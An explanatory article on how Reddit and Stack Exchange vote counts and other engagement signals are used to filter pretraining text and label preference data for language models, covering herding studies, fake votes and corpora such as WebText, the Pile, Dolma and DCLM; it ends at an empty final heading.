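# Upvotes and Engagement Counts as Training Signals for Language Models

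## How votes enter the training of language models

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word and can then write answers, essays or computer code. Its developers have more text than they want to use and no direct measure of its quality. Votes in online communities are a convenient substitute, because members have already voted on enormous numbers of posts and comments. Developers use these votes, and other engagement counts such as likes, shares, replies and views, to choose the text a model trains on and to decide which of two answers to treat as better.

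Quality is only one of many reasons people vote for a reply. On moral questions, voters may favor the most forceful denunciation over a carefully reasoned reply, and a model trained on their votes may learn to do the same. Whether this happens depends on how platforms count votes and how developers use the counts.

### Voting on Reddit and Stack Exchange

Reddit is a discussion site with more than 100,000 communities, or subreddits, each with its own topic and rules. A thread begins with a post, which may be a question, a story or a link to another site. Other users comment on the post and reply to each other's comments, so the thread branches. Any registered user can give each post or comment one upvote or one downvote. An item's score starts at one, for the author's own vote, then rises by one with each upvote and falls by one with each downvote. A comment that 12 readers vote up and 4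 vote down therefore has a score of 9. Researchers usually call this score karma, though Reddit uses that word for a running total tied to each user's account.

Votes also determine what later readers see. Glenski and Weninger (2016) explain in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that Reddit ranks each comment only against its siblings, the other replies to the same parent. A reply deep in the tree can therefore appear below a comment with a lower score. When Glenski and Weninger collected their data in 2013 and 2014, Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default. Popular threads often drew thousands, so many comments never had a reader.

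There are several ways to turn votes into an order. "Top" puts the highest score first. "Hot", an order for posts, also takes age into account. Under the formula referenced in the documentation of mitodl, an MIT software team that ran its own copy of Reddit's code, a post needs ten times the net votes to tie with one that is 12.5 hours newer. For example, a post from noon with 100 net votes ties with a post from 12:30 a.m. the next day that has 10.

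"Best", an order for comments, treats the votes so far as a sample, much like an opinion poll. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009), a blog post from a question-and-answer site for programmers, sets out the method. If *n* people have voted and a share *p* of them voted up, what is the lowest share of upvotes that the whole readership would plausibly give? With *z* = 1.645 for 95% confidence, the answer is:

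(*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√((*p*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/4*n*)/*n*)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Upvotes | Downvotes | Net votes | Lower bound | Place under "top" | Place under "best" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.56 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.68 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 3 | 3 |

The comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote moves ahead of the one with 40 and 20, because a larger share of its votes are upvotes and the sample is just large enough to trust. Someone who later downloads the thread usually cannot redo this calculation. Glenski and Weninger note that Reddit removed the separate vote totals from its pages in July 2014, and that the points it has displayed since then are only roughly accurate. A comment that 20 people liked and nobody disliked has the same score, 21, as one that 40 people liked and 20 disliked.

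Readers start at the top of a list, so a post's position affects how many votes it gets. *Consumers and Curators* (2017), a study of browsing and voting on Reddit, found that a user was about four times more likely to interact with the first post in a list than with the tenth. Interest also fell sharply between the 25th and 26th posts, where the first page ended. A high score therefore increases a post's exposure, meaning the number of people who see it and could vote on it, and this brings more votes. Personal recommendations now affect exposure too. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Reddit is taking a page out of TikTok's book* that Reddit began splitting its home feed in two in October 2026. "Following" shows only communities the user has joined, while "For You" adds posts that Reddit's software selects for that user.

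Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, also counts upvotes minus downvotes, but its rules make votes scarcer than on Reddit. In its 2009 post, Stack Overflow listed the differences: each user could cast at most 30 votes a day, few questions drew more than 30 answers, and downvoting reduced the voter's own reputation on the site, which it did not do on Reddit.

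The person who asked a question on Stack Exchange can also accept one answer, marking it as the one that helped most. Acceptance reflects only one reader's judgment, but that reader knows the problem and can often test the solution, for example by running the code. Someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly can't test the answers this way, and may simply accept the one that takes their side.

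### How a language model learns from text and from preferences

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer gathers a large body of text, called a corpus, and has the model predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next tokens slightly more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model picks up grammar, facts, styles of argument and the ways people talk about right and wrong. The choice of text matters because the model learns to produce the kinds of text found in the corpus, in roughly the proportions in which they occur.

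A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on smaller, more selective data. They usually start with examples of good answers and then use preferences between answers. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that developers use preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one.

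The basic unit is the preference pair: two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. From many such pairs the developer trains a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number. The usual method links the numbers to the labels through a simple equation. If the reward model gives response A the number *r*(A) and response B the number *r*(B), the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is

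1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If two responses have rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted chance that the first is preferred is 73%, compared with 50% if their rewards are equal. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The language model then writes many responses, the reward model rates them, and an algorithm makes highly rated responses more likely. A penalty normally keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting version.

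The label in such a pair is relative, so the preferred response may still be wrong, as Lambert points out. Even when judges record how strongly they prefer one response, developers commonly reduce that judgment to a choice between the two before training the reward model.

### Where votes come in

The simplest use of votes in pretraining is as a quality filter that keeps only items whose score reaches some minimum. Developers can filter comments or the web pages that posts link to. OpenAI filtered linked pages to build WebText, the training corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2. In an earlier and much smaller case, *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception* (Tran and Ostendorf, 2016) trained simple word-prediction models on eight subreddits and left out every comment with a score of zero or less. In the long threads it used, that rule removed 7.5%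 of comments in a subreddit for questions to women and 23.6% in one for world news.

Raising a score threshold by one point can change what it selects for. In *Talking to the crowd*, Jaech, Zayats and colleagues (2015) reported that slightly more than half of all Reddit comments had a score of exactly one, meaning that only the author had voted, and that only 5% scored lower. By those figures, a minimum score of one discards the 5% that voters pushed down. Raising the minimum to two discards more than 55% of comments, and nearly all of the additional ones are comments that readers ignored or never saw.

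A quality classifier extends the influence of votes to text that nobody voted on. The developer trains a small model to distinguish upvoted text, or pages that upvoted posts link to, from ordinary web text. The model then rates every document in the larger collection, and the developer keeps those that most resemble the upvoted examples. If upvoted text tends to have a certain tone, the classifier can learn to select for that tone even on sites without voting.

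In fine-tuning, votes can supply the labels: given two comments on the same post, the developer records the one with the higher score as the preferred response. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset consists of such pairs. Jaech and colleagues had already trained a program on a similar task in 2015. It compared two comments from a set of ten posted consecutively in the same thread, so that topic and timing were nearly equal, and predicted which would end with more karma. It was right 59% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The program relied on fairly crude features, such as word counts and lists of polite or profane words, and a modern model would analyze the text much better. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a score difference between two comments always reflects something in their wording.

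Reddit comments also differ from ordinary preference data because they are written by people rather than models. Lambert reports that preference training works best on responses from the model being trained, or a closely related one, because each model writes in its own style. Training on pairs of Reddit comments may therefore do little to help a model choose between responses it would produce itself.

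Developers can also collect reactions from the users of a finished product. Chat services show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer, or show two answers side by side and ask which is better. Lambert writes that some companies train later models on these reactions, while others use them only to compare models. Users normally see no running score, so there is little risk of herding, the tendency of voters to follow the score already displayed. But users are judging answers addressed to them, which gives an advantage to flattery and agreement. In a public thread, most voters are bystanders, and a reply can win their votes by attacking the person who asked.

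### Moral performance and careful judgment

Suppose someone writes: "My brother asked me for $2,000 to cover his rent. I have the savings, but he never repaid the last loan, so I said no. Was I wrong?"

One reply reads: "You let your own brother face eviction over money you don't even need. That is disgraceful. Anyone with a shred of decency would have paid without a second thought."

Another reads: "You had a fair reason to refuse, since he didn't repay you last time. But losing his home would hurt him far more than losing $2,000 would hurt you. If eviction is close, you could pay the landlord directly. I'd want to know why he missed the last repayment before blaming either of you."

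The second reply is an example of careful judgment, meaning moral judgment that weighs the facts, considers the other side and states its uncertainty. A reader can check for all of this in the text. The first reply looks like moral performance, which is moral talk shaped to win an audience's approval, but a reader can't determine the writer's motive from the text. The writer may have been evicted once and be entirely sincere. The writer of the second reply may have learned that the community approves of replies that appear balanced.

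For this reason, every test of what votes reward has to rely on signs in the text. One common sign is moral-emotional language, which is words with both moral and emotional meaning, such as "disgraceful". Others are certainty ("anyone with a shred of decency") and missing qualifications, as when the first reply leaves out the unpaid loan. Each sign can mislead, because some conduct is disgraceful, a confident condemnation of it may be the result of careful thought, and hedging can be empty. A study that counts such words measures style, and any conclusion about the quality of the judgment needs further argument.

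### The chain of claims

The worry about votes as a training signal rests on three claims, and it holds only if all three do.

Votes may favor moral performance over careful judgment. Tran and Ostendorf found that threads scored higher when their wording and grammar were closer to what was typical of their subreddit. This held in all eight communities they studied, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.53, while matches in topic showed no such pattern. The finding makes it plausible that voters respond to moral style too, but the study did not look at moral language, and a correlation cannot show that the style earned the votes.

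The second claim is that the filter or label passes the tendency on. How much it passes on depends heavily on the details of the procedure. In an invented collection of 100 condemning comments and 100 careful ones, a strict threshold might keep 60 of the condemning comments and 40 of the careful ones, which raises condemnation from 50% to 60% of the comments kept. A lenient threshold applied to the same votes might keep 90 and 85, which raises it only to 51%.

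The third claim is that the trained model shows the tendency in its own answers. It may not, since the voted text may be a small part of the corpus and later training may override its effect. Preference training can also enlarge a modest bias. Suppose condemning comments win 60% of the pairs, and the reward model's scores depend only on whether a comment condemns. The equation above then gives condemning comments a score 0.41 points higher. Suppose a language model that condemns half the time is then trained on that reward. The standard method multiplies its odds of condemning by e^(0.41/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting point. With β at 1, the trained model condemns 60% of the time, which matches the voters' preference. With β at 0.1, it condemns about 98% of the time.

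## What a vote count measures

Scores alone can't show whether voters favor moral performance, because a comment's score also depends on how many people saw it. A simple formula separates the two influences:

expected score = 1 + exposure × (upvote rate − downvote rate)

The 1 is the author's own vote, and exposure is the number of people who saw the comment. The upvote rate is the share of those people who voted it up, and the downvote rate is the share who voted it down.

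Suppose two comments each start with a score of 1. If 1,000 readers see comment A, and 5% upvote it while 1% downvote it, its expected score is 1 + 1,000 × 0.04 = 41. If only 200 readers see comment B, but 15% upvote it and 1% downvote it, its expected score is 1 + 200 × 0.14 = 29. Sorting by score puts A first, although B's readers upvoted three times as often. A developer who records A as the preferred response is mostly rewarding it for being seen by more readers.

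Nobody can work out the upvote and downvote rates from a score without knowing how many people read the comment. A score of 41 could come from 400 readers and a gap of 10 percentage points between the rates, or from 4,000 readers and a gap of one point. Public data on Reddit comments normally include the score but not the number of readers.

Luck adds to the problem, especially when few people see a comment. If ten readers see each of these comments and vote independently at the rates above, A gets no votes 54% of the time, and B gets none 17% of the time. Even with the full 1,000 readers for A and 200 for B, B finishes ahead about one time in ten.

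The formula also oversimplifies voting. Early votes change a comment's position, which changes its exposure, and the displayed score can change the rates.

### Posting time and position

A comment can only get votes from people who arrive after it is posted. Suppose 2,000 people read a thread, 1,500 of them in the first three hours. A comment posted in the first minute could reach all 2,000, while one posted in the fourth hour could reach at most 500. If 5% of readers upvote each comment and 1% downvote it, the expected scores are 81 and 21, including the one point each comment starts with. Jaech and colleagues found that early comments on Reddit were more likely to end with high karma. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset uses a rule about posting times to correct for this advantage.

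An early comment then extends its head start by collecting a few votes and moving up the page, where more of the later readers see it. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which people rated the same kind of posts under different orderings. Random order gave the least biased ratings. Ordering by popularity gave inconsistent results, because small early differences grew.

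Jaech and colleagues tested how well a program could pick the highest-scoring of ten consecutive comments using only their timing and their place in the tree of replies. It succeeded 22% to 31% of the time, depending on the subreddit, compared with 15% to 19% for random guessing (which exceeds 10% because comments can tie for the top score). Adding information about the text and the author raised accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points in four subreddits and lowered it in the other two. Better text features might have helped more, but timing and thread structure affect scores even among comments posted at nearly the same time.

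A commenter's reputation mattered less than one might expect. Jaech and colleagues identified the participant in each thread with the strongest record of high-scoring comments. That person wrote the top comment in 9.3% of threads in a science subreddit, where expertise counts, and in no more than 3.9% in any of the other five subreddits.

### Herding

Readers usually see a comment's score before they vote, and it may influence their vote. Ordinary voting data can't be used to tell how often this happens. The economist Sinan Aral told MIT News that a high score may reflect high quality, or earlier votes may have attracted more votes. To separate these explanations, researchers have to add votes at random, so that the comments with an extra vote are on average no better than the rest.

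*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments at an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. The researchers gave some new comments one upvote, gave others one downvote, and left the rest alone as a control group.

In a study quoted in *Meta*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a single planted upvote made the first person who viewed a comment 32% more likely to upvote it and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. Other users tended to correct planted downvotes with upvotes, so downvotes did not have the opposite effect. How strongly users followed earlier votes depended on the topic and on whether they saw the author as a friend or an enemy.

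In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), his own summary of the work, Taylor describes the result as path dependence, meaning that the final rating depends partly on which votes happened to come first. Two equally good comments can end up with very different ratings because the first reader of one was in a generous mood and upvoted it.

Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes their program found the newest post and randomly assigned it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with equal probability. It waited up to an hour before applying the assigned treatment, and recorded the post's score four days later. They subtracted their own vote before comparing the groups, so any remaining difference came from other people. They ran a separate experiment on comments, each time choosing the newest comment on a quickly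 rising post.

| Experiment | Effect of one planted upvote on the average final score | Effect of one planted downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on an unnamed news site | +25% | Other users corrected it |
| 93,019 Reddit posts | +11% | −5% |
| 96,486 Reddit comments | No significant change | −37% |

The extra upvote had its strongest effect on a post's chance of reaching a very high score. An upvoted post was 24.6% more likely than a control post to reach 2,000. In an earlier report on the same posts, *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015) found that the median final score was 2 with or without the extra vote. Herding may therefore matter most to a developer who keeps only very high-scoring items.

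Glenski and Weninger suggest a plausible reason why downvoted comments fell so much: in a long thread, one downvote could push a new comment out of the 200 that Reddit displayed by default. If so, a single careless reader could decide which of two comments is labeled "preferred" in a dataset.

The comment results deserve less trust than the post results. The three groups of posts were nearly equal in size, as they should be when each treatment is equally likely, but 35,704 comments received an upvote, 31,830 received a downvote and 28,952 received neither. Chance would almost never produce differences that large, so something probably went wrong in assigning or collecting the comments. The finding on upvotes is also less clear than it appears in the table, because tests that compared the full distribution of scores, not just the averages, did detect a difference.

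The two studies also measured somewhat different things. Glenski and Weninger point out that the site in the 2013 study ordered comments by time. A planted upvote could not move a comment up the page, so it must have worked mainly by changing how readers voted. Muchnik and colleagues concluded that it changed some readers' opinions and led more people to vote. On Reddit, a vote also changes a post's position, and Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the effect on posts to the added visibility, though they did not measure visibility. A developer who knew how many people had read each comment could therefore divide its votes by that number, but earlier votes would still have influenced the resulting rate.

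Voters may not notice social influence on their votes. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said it had little effect.

### Who votes, and how much goes without votes

Most readers never vote. Glenski and Weninger cite a common rule of thumb that about 90% of users in online communities only read, 9% edit or vote, and 1% contribute new material. In their 2015 report, Glenski and colleagues estimated that 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they see. This was a rough estimate, not derived from their data. The gap between it and the 10% who do more than read under the rule of thumb shows how little anyone outside Reddit knew about how many users vote.

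Low turnout matters because the upvote rate depends on both how many readers approve of a comment and how many of those readers vote. Suppose 1,000 people read both replies to the man who refused to pay his brother's rent, and 600 prefer the careful reply while 400 prefer the denunciation. If 2% of the first group and 10% of the second upvote their favorite, the less popular denunciation wins by 40 upvotes to 12. Angry readers may not vote more often in practice, but the score alone isn't enough to rule it out.

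The absence of downvotes is weak evidence that readers agreed with a comment. Reddit discourages people from downvoting anything except spam, off-topic remarks and other improper material, and Glenski and Weninger report that the vast majority of votes are upvotes. A reader who thinks a comment is badly reasoned may follow the rule and move on without voting.

Votes are scarce and concentrated on a few posts, so the mean score is much higher than the score of a typical post. In *Deconstructing the structure of online conversations on Reddit*, Yu and Dhillon (2022) sampled 500 posts from each of 500 subreddits in 2018, for a total of 250,000. The mean score was 68, the median was 6 and the highest was 88,908. Every post in the sample had at least one comment, so these figures leave out the most neglected posts.

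Scores also differ between communities. In the same sample, the average post scored 1.1 in one subreddit and about 1,635 in another, so a score of 50 would be high in the first and low in the second. Much of this difference probably comes from the number of readers, so a developer who pools communities and sorts by raw score will tend to pick posts from the largest ones. Yu and Dhillon themselves used a post's karma as their measure of its "quality", which shows how easily researchers can treat the two as interchangeable.

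### What different counts record

Platforms publish several kinds of engagement count, which can rank the same comments differently. Suppose that, in addition to A and B above, a comment C also reaches 1,000 readers but divides them, with 10% upvoting it and 6% downvoting it.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Upvotes | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| Downvotes | 10 | 2 | 60 |
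| Net score | 41 | 29 | 41 |
| Upvote ratio | 83% | 94% | 63% |

The net score hides the division. A and C tie at 41, though six times as many people voted against C.

The upvote ratio is the share of votes that are upvotes. Ranking by this ratio puts B first and C last. Exposure doesn't affect the ratio, because doubling the readers should double both kinds of vote. But the ratio doesn't measure how many readers cared enough to vote, so a dull comment with 5 upvotes from 1,000 readers and no downvotes has a ratio of 100%.

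Someone who has both the score and the ratio can calculate the total number of votes. If the ratio excludes the author's vote, the total is (score − 1) / (2 × ratio − 1), which gives 60 votes for A and 160 for C. The calculation becomes unreliable when the ratio is close to 50%, because a small rounding error then greatly changes the result. It also doesn't help with most preference pairs made from Reddit comments, because Reddit publishes a ratio only for posts.

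A like is an upvote on a site with no downvote. If A, B and C appeared on such a site, C would rank first with 100 likes, and the count would not include the 60 people who disliked it. Likes therefore favor material that some readers love, however many others hate it.

Shares and replies are harder to interpret because people use them to object as well as to approve. Someone may share a post to recommend it, mock it or warn others about it. Each share also brings in new readers, so a post that spreads because people are appalled can still collect likes. If posts full of moral-emotional language get more shares, the count alone can't show whether the people sharing them agreed.

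Reply counts have the same ambiguity. Twenty people might answer the denunciation of the brother by telling its author to be kinder, and the count would be the same as if all twenty had agreed. The count also doesn't show how many people took part. Yu and Dhillon note that two users replying back and forth can produce as many comments as a crowd replying once each. They suggest that a deep chain of replies can be a sign of controversy but can also come from a very specialized conversation. To use replies as a label, a developer would have to read them or train a model to judge whether each one agrees.

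View counts come closest to measuring exposure, though platforms define a view differently. If a platform counts people who scroll past a comment without reading it, the calculated upvote rate will be too low.

### Bought and automated votes

Some votes come from people trying to promote something, by hand or with programs, and AI has given them a new reason to do so. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes companies that plant disguised ads on Reddit, hoping chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini will mention their brands.

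Upvotes for such posts appear to be cheap. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) cites a seller advertising upvotes at 2 cents each, and calculates that about 40 cents would lift a planted post into the score range of posts that chatbots quote. That would buy 20 votes, more than three times the median score in Yu and Dhillon's sample. The price comes from the seller's page, so it doesn't show that the votes arrive or that Reddit fails to catch them.

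Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, wrote in a post on June 16, 2026 that the company revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes every day, as the advertising news site PPC Land reported. Reddit gave a similar figure in a July statement, which Engadget covered in *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. According to Social Media Today, the July figure was an average over the previous three months and referred to votes on posts. If so, it doesn't show how many fake votes Reddit removes from comments, which supply most of the preference pairs.

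The number of fake votes that remain depends on the share that Reddit detects, which these reports don't include. Two million removals a day would leave about 105,000 fake votes undetected at a 95% detection rate, and 500,000 at 80%. The reports also contain no information on how the fake votes are distributed. Threads that recommend products are a more obvious target than an argument about a brother's rent, because votes there can help sell something.

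Removing a fake vote also may not undo its effect. In Glenski and Weninger's Reddit experiment, upvoted posts finished 11% higher even with the planted vote subtracted, because other users had added real votes. A fake vote that Reddit removes after a day could leave a similar gain. A developer who downloads scores soon after posts go up may also record fake votes that Reddit hasn't yet removed.

Real users can also distort a count. In vote brigading, which Glenski and Weninger list as a form of manipulation, members of a group go to a thread together and vote the same way. Every account may belong to a real person, so a check for bots would miss the brigading, but the score would reflect the group's campaign more than the judgment of the thread's usual readers.

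## Filtering web text by votes

Much of the text on the web is spam, menus and product listings. Developers began using votes on Reddit links to choose which pages to keep, because several upvotes meant that at least a few people had thought the link worth a click. Later they trained classifiers to find similar pages that nobody had voted on.

### Minimum scores for linked pages

Radford and colleagues (2019) introduced this method in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, OpenAI's paper on GPT-2. To build the WebText corpus, they collected links that Reddit users had posted, kept those with at least 3 karma, and extracted the text from the linked pages. The paper treats the score as a sign that users found a link interesting, educational or just funny, which is a looser standard than quality. Users also vote on the Reddit post rather than the page it links to, so someone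 who upvotes an angry headline without opening the article still helps get the article into the corpus.

OpenAI did not release WebText, so other developers rebuilt it. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, describe an extended version, OpenWebText2, which they made for a public training corpus of 825 gibibytes. They worked in five steps:

1. Extract every web address from Reddit posts up to April 2020, along with the scores of the posts.
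2. Merge repeated posts of the same address and give the address one aggregate score.
3. Remove addresses with an aggregate score below 3.
4. Download the remaining pages and extract their text.
5. Remove pages that are near-duplicates of others.

The filtered version has 17.1 million documents. A raw version, which removes duplicate URLs but doesn't filter by score, has 69.5 million. The filter kept 25% of the documents but 34% of the text, because the kept pages are longer, averaging about 3,850 bytes compared with 2,440 for the rest.

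Votes account for only part of the drop, because the fifth step also removed duplicate documents. Gao and colleagues report a duplicate rate of 28% for OpenWebText2. If they removed that share after applying the score rule, about 23.8 million pages had passed the rule, or 34% of the raw version.

A minimum score of 3 is a weak test, because a post starts with one point and needs only two net votes from other people. Two friends could supply them, or someone could buy them for 4 cents at the advertised price of 2 cents a vote. The rule still removes many pages, because most posts attract little attention. In the Reddit posts that Glenski and colleagues collected in 2013 and 2014, the median final score was 2, so a minimum of 3 would have removed at least half of them.

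The number of people who see a link often determines whether the page passes the filter. Suppose each link starts with a score of 1 and needs a score of 3 to pass. If 1,000 people see a link to a mediocre page, and each has a 1% chance of upvoting it and a 0.5% chance of downvoting it, its expected score is 6 and it passes about 82% of the time. If only 10 people see a link to a better page, and each has a 10% chance of upvoting it and no chance of downvoting it, its expected score is 2 and it passes about 26% of the time.

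The second step, combining the scores of repeated posts, may weaken the test further, but Gao and colleagues do not explain how they did it. Judging from the wording of the rule, if they added the scores, a link that three people posted and nobody voted on would pass, because each post starts with one point. If they used the highest score or the average, the link would score 1 and fail. Under addition, the filter partly counts how often people share a link, whether or not they approve of it.

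A threshold this low probably reflects little of the voters' taste, since it accepts almost anything a few people liked. A stricter cutoff would amplify any bias in the votes.

### Dolma's rule for comments

Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, applied a similar rule to text that people had voted on directly. Dolma is an open corpus of three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI, and about 89 billion of those tokens (3%) come from Reddit posts and comments. Soldaini and colleagues removed every comment with a score (upvotes minus downvotes) below 3. They also removed comments shorter than 500 characters, anything deleted by its author or a moderator, and everything from 26,123 banned or sexually explicit subreddits.

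The vote rule mainly removes comments that only the author voted on. These made up slightly more than half of all Reddit comments in the 2015 figures from Jaech and colleagues.

The length rule may affect moral language more than the vote rule does. Both replies to the man who refused to pay his brother's rent are under 300 characters, so Dolma, which requires at least 500, would exclude them whatever their scores. A careful reply is more likely than a one-line denunciation to reach 500 characters, because it takes space to set out the facts and consider the other side, but a tirade can also be that long.

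Soldaini and colleagues give two reasons for removing low-scoring comments, both based on earlier research. The first is that these comments are more likely to be deep in a thread. Their position affects how many people see them, but it does not show that they are bad. The second is that content that leads to emotionally charged exchanges is more likely to score low.

The second reason seems to conflict with the worry about moral performance, because if low-scoring comments provoke the angriest exchanges, removing them should make the corpus calmer. But both could be true. Dolma's reason concerns low-scoring comments, the worry mostly concerns high-scoring ones, and comments need not get steadily calmer as scores rise. Suppose that in some community personal insults usually end at −5, calm answers at 4 and eloquent condemnations at 40. A minimum score of 3 removes the insults and keeps the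 other two groups, while a minimum of 20 leaves only the condemnations.

Dolma also separates Reddit comments from their context. Soldaini and colleagues trained small models on Reddit text in three formats: whole threads, partial threads, and each post or comment as its own document. They adopted the last format because it gave the best results on their tests. A model trained on Dolma may therefore be trained on a verdict on someone's conduct without the story that prompted it.

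### From upvoted pages to the rest of the web

A minimum vote score can filter only pages that people have voted on. For GPT-3, OpenAI wanted to use Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages that has no votes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish trusted text, including WebText, Wikipedia and books, from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. The classifier then scored every page between 0 and 1 by how closely it resembled the trusted text.

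GPT-3's filter used a random cutoff for each page instead of a fixed one. For a page with score *s*, it drew a number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 − *s*. The chance of keeping the page is therefore (2 − *s*)^−α, where a larger α makes the filter stricter. OpenAI set α to 9. Gao and colleagues used the same method for the Common Crawl part of the Pile but set α to 3 because they needed more text.

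| Classifier score | Chance of keeping the page, α = 3 | Chance of keeping the page, α = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 42% |

The random draw keeps some pages that look nothing like the trusted text. Gao and colleagues set α to 3 and kept 24% of their Common Crawl pages. By their figures, GPT-3's setting would have kept 6%.

Gao and colleagues used only OpenWebText2 as the trusted text. Reddit votes on links thus influenced the choice of another 227 gibibytes of text from pages that Reddit users may never have seen. Other parts of the Pile rely on engagement counts too. Gao and colleagues took up to three answers per question from Stack Exchange, each with at least three upvotes. They also took projects with more than 100 stars, which are similar to likes, from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Together with OpenWebText2 and the filtered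 Common Crawl pages, these sources make up about 41% of the Pile by weight.

A smaller part of the dataset, taken from the technology and business discussion site Hacker News, uses reply counts. To turn the site's branching threads into continuous text, Gao and colleagues started from each top-level comment and repeatedly moved to the reply with the most replies. They chose this as an easy way to find a long conversation, but it also favors comments that provoke an argument.

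### The DataComp-LM classifier

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested filters more systematically. They kept the model design and training procedure fixed, changed only the training text, and compared the resulting models on the same tests. Their best filter was a fastText classifier, a simple program that judges a document only by the words and pairs of adjacent words it contains.

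They trained it on 400,000 examples, half positive and half negative. The negative examples were random web pages that had already passed basic checks for spam and repetition. The positive examples came from two sources:

- OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training AI assistants, supplied 100,000 examples.
- r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations, supplied the rest, which by subtraction is about 100,000. Each example joined a question to its top-scoring answer. The question needed a score of at least 0 and at least three comments, and the answer needed a score of at least 5. If answers tied, the longest won.

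Votes helped choose about a quarter of the classifier's training examples. An answer needed only four net votes besides its author's own, but it also had to outscore every other answer in the thread, which favors early answers.

Li and colleagues then scored all the remaining web pages and kept the top 10%. Earlier steps had already removed most of the original 240 trillion tokens, and the final dataset, DCLM-Baseline, contains 3.8 trillion. The team chose the positive examples and the cutoff by training models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and comparing them on two sets of tests. CORE averages results on 22 tasks in areas such as reading, common sense and factual knowledge, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%.

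| Positive examples for the classifier | Share of pages kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | All | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, as for GPT-3 | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
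| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |

The classifier trained on OpenWebText2 did worst on CORE, worse even than using no classifier. Selecting text that resembles what Reddit users upvote is evidently not enough to improve a model on these tests. The gain more likely comes from the question-and-answer format or from the synthetic assistant data. The comparison has no row for ExplainLikeImFive without OpenHermes, so it cannot show how much the upvoted answers contributed.

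Some of the gaps are small, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully explore how much results vary between training runs. But the main result held under better training settings, where the classifier raised CORE from 39.7 to 44.1 and MMLU from 25.5 to 38.3. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline, scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was trained with 6.6 times as much computing power.

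Such gains may come from leakage, in which test questions appear in the training text. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, describes an experiment that mixed 35 documents containing test questions into nearly 100,000 web pages and ranked them all with several classifiers. The DataComp-LM classifier ranked every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, in the top 5%. Keeping only the top 5% of pages makes such questions about 20 times as common in the training text.

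Leakage probably does not explain the MMLU result, however. When Li and colleagues removed every MMLU question they could detect in DCLM-Baseline and trained the model again, its score rose from 51.8 to 52.7. Their search looked for matching text, so it could have missed reworded questions.

A filter that leads to high test scores also doesn't necessarily choose what people consider good writing. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI students and professors to judge whether 499 web documents would be useful for training. The filter that agreed with them most worked by prompting a language model about each document. Given a document that people had rated good and one they had rated bad, it ranked the good one higher about 82% of the time, compared with 73% for both the best and the worst fastText classifiers. Yet the model trained on its choices scored only 28.5 on CORE, while several fastText classifiers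 led to scores above 31. "Quality" in "quality filter" therefore mostly means usefulness for passing tests, and none of the 22 CORE tasks tests moral judgment.

### Current use

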